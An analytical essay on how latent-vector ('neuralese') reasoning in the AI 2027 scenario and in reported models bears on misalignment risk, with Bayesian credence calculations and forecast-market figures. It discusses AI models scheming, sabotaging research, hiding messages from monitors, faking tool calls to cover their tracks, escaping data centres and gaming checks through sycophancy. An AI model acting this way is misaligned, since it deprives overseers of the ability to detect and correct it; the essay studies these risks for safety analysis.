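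OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. The developers don't train its reasoning to look good, and they add programs that reword it so the model can't easily hide a code in its choice of words. Safer-1 is still misaligned because, as *AI 2027* puts it, "the training environment is largely the same". But it can't plot much without people noticing. Researchers use it to try new training methods. They train many misaligned models, read each one's thoughts to see how its goals differ from what they intended, and adjust the training. By January 2028 they have a method that produces Safer-2, which has the intended goals.

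Readable reasoning matters for only part of this ending. Safer-3 is already less transparent, and researchers trust it because of other evidence. It designs Safer-4, which is vastly more intelligent than any person, and AI systems write most of the tests meant to show that Safer-4 is safe. The safety team members know that if they have made a mistake, they will find out too late. In the story, reading the models' thoughts helps people find a good training method while the models are still weak enough to control, but it does not let them check the most powerful model directly.

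### Hidden goals or changed goals

In the plot, reasoning in vectors could make the models more capable, hide goals they would have had anyway, or change which goals they form. Comparing the models in the two endings helps to separate these effects.

| Model | Reasons in | Training | Goals in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | English | broad reinforcement learning | mostly as intended |
| Agent-3 | vectors as well as text | more training on independent work | misaligned, but not plotting |
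| Agent-4 | vectors as well as text | far more of the same, with better methods | plotting against OpenBrain |
| Safer-1 | English | largely the same as Agent-4's | misaligned, but readable |
| Safer-2 | English | a new method that rewards the right goals | as intended |

Agent-3 and Agent-4 both reason in vectors, so AI 2027 attributes the shift from flattery to plotting to Agent-4's extra training. Agent-4 and Safer-1 have similar training, and both are misaligned, although only Agent-4 reasons in vectors. Safer-1 and Safer-2 both reason in English, but Safer-2 has different goals because of a new training method. Agent-3 differs from Agent-2 in both design and training, but the scenario attributes the difference in their goals entirely to training.

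The scenario therefore gives little support to the idea that reasoning in vectors itself produces different goals. This shows only what the writers believed, and a story with the opposite assumption would have made Safer-1 better behaved than Agent-4 from the start. But they had thought in detail about vector reasoning and its dangers, and they chose to have misalignment persist after it was removed.

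The vectors still affect goals indirectly, because they determine what overseers can see and correct. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 judge Agent-4's behaviour during training, and their judgements become part of its reward. If Agent-3 could read Agent-4's thoughts, it might be able to tell honest answers from answers that only look honest, and the training could reward the honest ones. Safer-2, by contrast, gets better goals because people read its predecessors' thoughts and changed the training.

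The text clearly supports the claim that vector reasoning increases capability, but it gives no good measure of how much. Agent-4 speeds up AI research by a factor of 70 and Safer-1 by only 20. However, Safer-1 also uses Agent-2's older pretraining and has its reasoning reworded, so the gap isn't due to vectors alone. Two months later Safer-2, which still reasons in English, roughly matches what Agent-4 could do in October. Even in the story, vector reasoning brings high capability sooner but isn't the only way to reach it. The delay still matters because OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent.

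### If the agents kept reasoning in English

"AI 2027" says that the first AI systems to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and its story "importantly different and more optimistic".

Much of the plot of AI 2027 would stay the same if its models reasoned in readable text. Agency training would still reward models for looking good, Agent-3 would still flatter its users, and something like Agent-4 would probably still develop drives that its developers never intended. OpenBrain would still be racing DeepCent. But Agent-4 would find it much harder to sabotage research for months and plan a successor loyal to itself, because both take long reasoning that people could read. In September the safety team would have had written plans to show the committee, not just alarms from unreliable probes. In the race ending,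 two changed votes would have reversed the committee's decision.

Better evidence might not have changed those votes, since evidence helps only if the people in charge are willing to fall behind a competitor because of it. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders ignore a growing number of urgent warnings. In the slowdown ending, they shut Agent-4 down only after researchers have caught it hiding major discoveries, and the writers remark that far less evidence would have convinced most people.

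In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, so together they do as much thinking as 15 million people. Their reasoning also has to be monitored, but no human staff could read all of it, so weaker models would have to. If those models resemble Agent-3, their reports would be aimed more at looking good than at giving people an accurate picture. They would catch a plainly written plan, but they might miss one spread over thousands of innocent-looking messages.

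The scenario also mentions two other ways text could stop being useful to overseers. Models might learn to reason in an artificial language that is more efficient than English but hard for people to read. Or companies might train written reasoning to look good, and models might learn to pass each other hidden messages in harmless-looking text. The small Gemini experiment described earlier partly showed the second, since pressure on the reasoning text made a model mention its exploits less often. The plot depends on a model that can plan at length without its overseers noticing, and reasoning in vectors is only one way this could happen.

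### Critics and replies

*AI 2027* states that, as far as its writers knew, no leading company was using latent-vector reasoning in its best models. They guessed that it brought too little benefit to justify the less efficient training, and predicted that this would change by about April 2027 as methods improved and more of the training came after pretraining. They said that if they were wrong about vectors, artificial languages or misleading English could play a similar role. After publication, some critics accused the writers of misleading readers by building the story on a hypothetical technology. The writers had been open about this, but the critics were right that the story's main failure of oversight depended on an engineering advance that nobody had made.

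The September 2026 reports about GPT-6 Astra made the charge look weaker, because a leading company seemed to be using some form of recurrence. But the reported design is much more limited than Agent-3's. If a harmful plan took 1,000 layers of processing, a model with 100 layers would have to put some of its intermediate results into words about ten times, and a monitor might notice one of them. A model that looped its layers twice would still have to do so about five times. Agent-3 could work through the whole plan in vectors, store it in the shared memory and let another copy continue the next day. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as OpenAI's chief scientist said, Astra is far closer to the model that loops twice than to Agent-3. The reported loops also do not give a model a lasting memory made of vectors.

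Even the 100-layer model is safe only if the plan needs that many sequential steps and the model describes its intermediate results honestly. For the reasons given in earlier sections, neither is certain.

One critic who thinks the scenario's overall forecast is about right agrees that neuralese would increase capability and set back alignment. The critic is unsure it will arrive on the scenario's schedule, because training it efficiently would take a breakthrough, and is more confident that iterated distillation and amplification will work. The critic still expects people to lose control of AI, most likely in 2028, so on this view neuralese makes a bad outcome more likely but isn't necessary for one.

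The same critic predicts that systems like Agent-3 will lie to their operators and try to escape from their data centres, and that hardly anyone except alignment researchers will care. If that is right, hiding a model's goals makes less difference than the scenario suggests, because exposing them wouldn't stop the race. The critic therefore finds the slowdown ending wildly optimistic. This disagreement is about how companies and governments would behave, so research on latent vectors can't resolve it.

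Other objections concern the AI's goals. The critic finds it plausible that Agent-4 would simply like succeeding at tasks, but thinks it would more likely have a messy collection of desires loosely linked to its training rewards. This is close to the scenario, in which Agent-4 also has many conflicting drives. Another reader asked why the AI in the race ending kills everyone and then creates human-like creatures to sit in offices and approve of its research. If Agent-4 has some use for beings like us, killing people seems like a mistake even by its own standards. The writers replied that they were very uncertain about what goals AI systems would have and had chosen to depict a fairly grim outcome.

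In the supplement to AI 2027, three of its writers estimated how likely it was that a desire for reward would be prominent among Agent-3's goals, and their answers ranged from 5 to 50 per cent. The arguments they list for and against this goal concern whether training would reward it, whether people develop anything similar and how it would carry over to new situations. These arguments would apply equally to a model that reasons in English.

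## How far adoption should move a credence

*AI 2027* had to specify whether vector reasoning would change its agents' goals. Someone who only wants to estimate the danger can spread their credence over both possibilities, but they still have to work out how far that credence should move when they learn that AI companies have adopted vector reasoning. Nobody has measured the quantities this depends on, so any percentage below without a named source is an illustration.

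### Today's credence already allows for adoption

A conditional credence is the probability a person assigns to one claim on the assumption that another is true. Take someone who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the first AI systems able to do most research will be dangerously misaligned, and an even chance that these systems will reason in long chains of vectors. If this person's credence given adoption is 20 per cent, their credence without adoption has to be 10 per cent, because today's figure is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

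```
credence today = P(adoption) × credence with adoption
               + P(no adoption) × credence without adoption

0.15 = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10
```

News of adoption should raise this person's credence from 15 to 20 per cent, and news that companies have ruled it out should lower it to 10. The risk is twice as high with adoption as without, but the news raises the estimate by only a third because the original 15 per cent already included the possibility of adoption. Someone who would raise their estimate on news of adoption, but wouldn't lower it on news that companies had stuck with text, is making a mistake.

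The more a person expected adoption, the less it should change their credence. In the next table, today's credence is fixed at 15 per cent and adoption always doubles the risk.

| Chance of adoption | Credence after adoption | Credence if companies stay with text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 15.8% | 7.9% |

If someone was already 90 per cent sure that companies would adopt latent reasoning, its adoption raises their credence by less than one percentage point. It would be more surprising if companies stayed with text, and that would cut the credence almost in half.

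A Bayes factor measures how strongly a piece of news bears on a claim. It is the probability of the news if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, and it multiplies the odds:

```
odds after the news = odds before × P(news if misaligned) / P(news if not misaligned)
```

In the example with even odds, 10 of the 15 percentage points of misalignment fall in cases with adoption, so the probability of adoption is 67 per cent if the systems are misaligned. Of the 85 points without misalignment, 40 fall in cases with adoption, so the probability is 47 per cent if they are not. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 1.42. A credence of 15 per cent means odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176. Multiplying by 1.42 gives odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4, which is a credence of 20 per cent again.

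An unconfirmed report should move the credence less because it only makes adoption more likely. If it raises the chance of adoption from 50 to 80 per cent, the new credence is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 18 per cent.

### How likely forecasters think adoption is

Fabien Roger opened a market called *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site. The market's probability of "yes" was 47 per cent in December 2025, down from 56 per cent in May. Only about ten people had traded, so one confident trader could have moved the probability a long way. Both figures predate the reports about Astra.

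The remaining 53 per cent includes outcomes other than long vector reasoning. The market concerns the first publicly announced system that speeds up progress in AI capabilities thirtyfold. It resolves "yes" only if this system stays within Roger's limit of 100,000 serial operations between readable words and uses at least a million operations per answer. A system that used fewer than a million operations per answer would therefore produce a "no" even without any vector reasoning.

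A model could do a fair amount of silent thinking within the limit of 100,000 sequential steps and still count as using text. Roger points out that a human brain would need 1 minute 40 seconds to perform that many steps if a neuron takes a millisecond to respond. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* sets a stricter limit of 10,000 operations. Its author was slightly more confident than the market that AI companies would keep to the current approach.

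Another market, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, covers an earlier and looser milestone and runs to the end of 2030. The price of "yes" was 70 per cent in February 2026, down from 86 per cent three months before. The model has to be state of the art and have millions of users. But the guiding principle is whether people can follow the model's thinking, so a mixture of text, images and video could also count as neuralese.

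Thirteen forecasters answered the Metaculus question *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025). Their median date for a public release was June 2027, with a quarter of the probability before mid-September 2026 and a quarter after September 2028.

These are small groups answering different questions, but none treats adoption as a remote possibility. Anyone who roughly shares their view should be between the 50 and 70 per cent rows of the table above. If adoption doubles the risk, news of adoption should then raise their credence by about three to five points.

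### Whether a goal forms and whether anyone notices

So far the example has treated misalignment as a single event. For vector reasoning, it helps to multiply the chance that a harmful goal forms by the chance that it goes undetected if it forms.

| Effect of vector reasoning | Harmful goal forms | Goes undetected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Worse detection only | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
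| More harmful goals only | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Both effects | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

With these numbers, worse detection alone adds 4.5 percentage points, and more harmful goals alone add 2.5. Together they add 8.5 points, more than the sum of the two, because the additional harmful goals are also harder to catch. A person who rejects the four-premise argument about human concepts could still think vectors raise the risk from 7.5 to 12 per cent.

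Two people can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the update if they are estimating different things. Worse detection alone doesn't change the chance that a harmful goal forms, but it raises by more than half the chance that one forms and nobody catches it.

By the averaging rule, someone who expects both effects and gives adoption even odds should already put the chance of an undetected harmful goal at 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.075, or about 11.8 per cent. If they learn that adoption has happened, they should raise that estimate to 16 per cent, a rise of about four points rather than the full 8.5-point difference between the estimates with and without adoption.

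The two columns also affect each other over time, because developers who miss a harmful goal in one model won't change how the next one learns. Without the written reasoning, people can still watch what a model does, test it in staged situations and probe its vectors, though probes have so far mostly found behaviour that researchers planted.

### Published credences and their conditions

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at 25 per cent, assuming a somewhat better than human-level model that is trained with human feedback, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. His report does not discuss how the human prior might affect a long chain of thought. Roger thinks this is probably because the most prominent systems at the time answered in a single forward pass. If so, Carlsmith lowered his figure little, if at all, on account of readable reasoning, and a return to hidden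 reasoning would not be a reason to raise it.

Roger's own estimate of the chance of scheming moved from about 25 per cent, which he might have guessed in 2022, to about 15 per cent. Both figures are for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. He explains in a footnote to *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* that 15 per cent is his actual best guess and allows for measures people might take against scheming, so it would presumably be higher if nobody took any. He also says that his arguments barely change his view of vastly superhuman systems.

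Roger's move from 25 to 15 per cent divided his odds by about 1.9. If all of that came from human-like written reasoning, losing it would bring him back to 25 per cent. But he also relies on the similarity between a model's short and long reasoning, on rewards that do not favour schemers, and on the more general lesson that the first systems that seemed capable of scheming were reassuring in ways earlier theorists had not publicly predicted. If human-like reasoning accounts for half of his update on a log-odds scale, losing it would multiply his odds by about 1.4 and put him at roughly 20 per cent.

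Even that may be too large an update, because his 15 per cent already allows for some loss of readability. He gave his prediction about readable text every 1,000 steps only even odds of being true for this kind of AI.

A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* compares the risk with and without readable reasoning. Even with generous assumptions about how easy alignment is, the commenter puts the risk of disaster at no less than about 10 per cent, and at perhaps 20 per cent if the chain of thought disappears. The commenter's own estimate of outright alignment failure is 40 to 60 per cent, rising to 60 to 80 per cent without the chain of thought.

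These jumps are nearly the same size in odds, though they look different. Going from 10 to 20 per cent multiplies the odds by 2.25, as does going from 40 to 60. Going from 60 to 80 multiplies them by about 2.7. Each pair compares a future with readable reasoning to one without it, so it doesn't give the update from today's credence, which averages over both futures. If the two futures are equally likely, the 10 and 20 per cent estimates average to 15, and learning that readable reasoning will be lost would raise the credence from 15 to 20 per cent.

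The commenter's reason is that every known plan for aligning these systems is unreliable and would benefit greatly from a reasonably faithful chain of thought. This reason concerns catching and correcting bad goals, and it doesn't support the idea that reasoning in vectors produces different goals.

Greenblatt also ties the estimate to opaque reasoning. In a forum comment from before the first reasoning models, he considered a future in which AI systems can automate research but can't do any significant planning without writing it down. He argued that if they also can't hide messages in their text, most accounts of how misalignment becomes dangerous, including scheming, no longer apply. He gave this future a chance of around 15 per cent.

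His 15 per cent can be combined with Carlsmith's 25 per cent chance of scheming overall. If scheming has almost no chance in this transparent future, its chance otherwise must be 0.25 / 0.85, or about 29 per cent. Learning that AI systems can plan silently would then add only four percentage points, while learning that they can't would remove nearly all the risk. Someone who always expected strong models to plan inside a single forward pass has little reason to be alarmed by the adoption of latent vectors. It matters more to people like Roger, whose optimism depends partly on dangerous plans being too long to fit in one pass.

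### Adoption as a sign of other changes

Adoption of latent reasoning can be evidence of danger even if latent reasoning doesn't cause that danger. Recurrence is a bigger handicap in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, so *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* infers that recurrent designs become more attractive as developers devote more of their computing power to reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning may itself lead to worse goals, whether a model reasons in words or vectors.

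For example, suppose developers are equally likely to use heavy or light reinforcement learning. The risk is 20 per cent with heavy training and 10 per cent with light training, and vectors make no difference to it. Developers adopt vectors in 80 per cent of the heavy cases and 20 per cent of the light ones:

```
risk with adoption    = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18
risk without adoption = 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.12
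```

Someone who learns only of the adoption should raise their credence from 15 to 18 per cent, even though the vectors don't affect the risk. Banning them would not lower the risk if developers kept the same training. Someone who already knew that the training was heavy should have been at 20 per cent before the news and should stay there. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, here the heavy training, affects both adoption and the risk.

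Much of this signal is probably already known for today's leading models, since their developers already use a great deal of reinforcement learning. Anyone who raised their estimate because of that should not raise it again for the same reason when the models start to reason in vectors.

Other changes could coincide with the adoption of looped models. Researchers have studied these models since 2023, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* asks why a leading company would start using them now. One possible answer is that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. The essay also mentions the recent increase in training many agents together, since agents might communicate more easily in vectors than in English. But it identifies no reason why looped models in particular would help with that.

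Adoption might also be evidence about the developer, since a company that gives up readable reasoning may be under heavy pressure from competitors or may care less about oversight. The strength of that evidence depends on what other companies would have done. Another commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* predicts that every AI company, including Anthropic, would use neuralese as soon as it made models meaningfully better and its immediate side effects were under control. If so, adoption mostly shows that the technology works and is little help in identifying careless companies.

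The confounding could also work in the opposite direction. A cautious developer might adopt vector reasoning only once it had good tools for reading vectors, so its adoption would be a sign of better detection. A forecaster should count all these signals, but someone deciding whether to restrict vector reasoning needs to know only the effect of the vectors themselves.

### Four kinds of adoption

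"Adoption" covers designs that call for very different updates. The next table compares four of them with an equally capable model that reasons in text and has had as much reinforcement learning, so the numbers leave out confounding. The last row assumes that the memory is added to long recurrence shaped by reinforcement learning.

| Design | Harmful goal forms | Goes undetected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
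| Text reasoning | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| A few loops near current depth | 15% | 55% | 8.3% |
| Long recurrence distilled from text | 16% | 65% | 10.4% |
| Long recurrence shaped mainly by reinforcement learning | 20% | 80% | 16.0% |
| Vector memory kept across tasks | 22% | 90% | 19.8% |

A few loops should hardly change the estimate, because the model still has to write a word after each short computation, and training still scores those words. The small allowance for worse detection is there because a model may need less hidden reasoning to evade oversight than many people thought.

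Agents act through tool calls, such as a command to run a program. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model that can fake these calls does not have to work out a complete escape plan in one pass. It only has to find a way to fake a call, and it can then use fake calls to hide further reasoning or cover its tracks. The essay bases this on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt, whom the essay quotes, those agents faked some of their calls.

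The essay's author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth would be enough for a model to invent a robust method of this kind, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors on the SHADE-Arena test. By that estimate, doubling the layers would improve this ability by only 26 to 31 per cent, if it rises smoothly with depth. Repeating the same layers may also have quite a different effect from adding new ones.

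Loops also make much deeper models more likely, because developers can add more loops later. If a few loops in today's models raised the chance of long, reward-trained recurrence in later models from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of an undetected harmful goal in those later models would rise from 11.8 to 12.6 per cent. Even with this indirect effect, the update is only about one percentage point.

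In long recurrence distilled from text, a model learns to replace written reasoning with vectors, as Coconut did. It starts with the text-based model's goals, good or bad. Its vectors must also serve the same function as written steps that resemble human reasoning, so its concepts should stay familiar, at least at first. Roger also expects this kind of reasoning to stay fairly human-like, so the table adds only one point for harmful goals.

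Detection worsens more, because nobody can read the reasoning while the model is working. But researchers can check the vectors against the written solutions the model learned from, and they can run the older text-based model on the same tasks to see where their behaviour differs. The increase from 7.5 to about 10 per cent assumes that developers use these checks and don't follow the distillation with a long period of reinforcement learning, which would put the model in the next case.

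Long recurrence shaped mainly by reinforcement learning is where the argument about human concepts has most force, because neither the training data nor the score requires human-like steps. The figure of 20 per cent for harmful goals is itself an average. It gives one chance in three that the argument is right and doubles the probability to 30 per cent, and two chances in three that vectors have no effect on which goals form:

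```
0.20 = 1/3 × 0.30 + 2/3 × 0.15
```

Someone who finds the argument convincing could reasonably use a figure close to 30. If the first AI systems that really matter don't mainly use text, much of what researchers have learned about how training shapes a model would also be less useful, because conclusions from text-based models may not apply to those systems. *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* makes this point about studies of inductive biases, the tendencies of training to favour some solutions over others.

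This kind of training would be riskier on some tasks, and Roger is most afraid of those that reward "robust sycophancy". To score well on them, a model has to guess what result its developers hope for, then produce consistent evidence for it that stands up to their checks. A model that reasons in text would have to prepare much of this in writing, but one that reasons in long chains of vectors could work out both the guess and the evidence without leaving any record, and training would reward it for doing this well.

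Even a model with long recurrence normally stops when it has finished its answer, and it begins the next task from text. Vector memory kept across tasks would remove this limit, letting the model continue an unfinished line of thought days later. The memory would also change after release, so the model people use a month later would differ somewhat from the one developers tested. The table therefore raises both the chance of a harmful goal and the chance that nobody notices it.

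A similar problem could arise in a model that still writes out its reasoning but keeps learning while in use, possibly through changes to its own weights. Several commenters on the two essays compare this continual learning to neuralese, because a transcript of the model's latest reasoning wouldn't show everything that earlier experience had contributed. One of them adds that models that learn quickly from their own inventions might develop new concepts and languages, which would make even a written chain of thought hard to translate.

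*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* expresses less concern. It argues that a model that cannot plan an attack in one forward pass has to write the plan down, no matter where it learned the relevant facts, unless it has come across a complete strategy for defeating its safety measures. This reply is convincing for memories that contain only facts, but less so for memories that contain partly finished plans, which would leave the model less to work out in writing. For a text-reasoning model with a memory of this kind, a total of 10 or 11 per cent seems more reasonable than the table's 19.8.

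### What would change the estimate

Comparing the goals that form under written and latent reasoning would give the most useful evidence. Suppose a large, well-run experiment is four times as likely to find a difference if vectors affect goals as if they don't, and four times as likely to find no difference if they don't as if they do. A positive result would raise the probability that vectors affect goals from one in three to two in three, and the probability of a harmful goal in the reinforcement-learning case from 20 to 25 per cent. A null result would lower the probability of a harmful goal to about 17 per cent. A test on a model the size of GPT-2 would warrant a Bayes factor much closer to 1.

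Detection would look better if developers could force a long chain of vectors through readable text every 1,000 steps without hurting the model's performance. It would look even better if a decoder found harmful goals that training had produced by accident, and researchers then confirmed them from the model's behaviour. Detection would look worse if models faked tool calls to hide their actions while their written reasoning looked normal, or if a new model could suddenly complete much longer tasks without writing anything down.

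The estimate for looped models depends largely on whether extra loops keep improving performance. If performance levels off after three or four loops, developers have little reason to add more, and the allowance for future models can shrink. If a little further training makes a model work well with hundreds of loops, the estimate should move towards the figures for long recurrence. Developers could settle part of this by publishing how their models perform with different numbers of loops.

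Information about training would help to separate the effect of vectors from the effect of rewards. If a company adopted long recurrence without increasing its reinforcement learning, the evidence from that adoption would be less confounded by rewards. If it did both, outsiders should raise their overall estimate but attribute only part of the increase to the vectors. Keeping a model's long-term memory in ordinary text would count in favour of any of these designs.

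Good behaviour in everyday use should move the estimate much less, because a model with good goals and a model that hides bad ones would both behave well most of the time. For example, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Astra is better aligned than Sol in day-to-day work, but is also harder to monitor and avoids cheating where it would expect to be caught.
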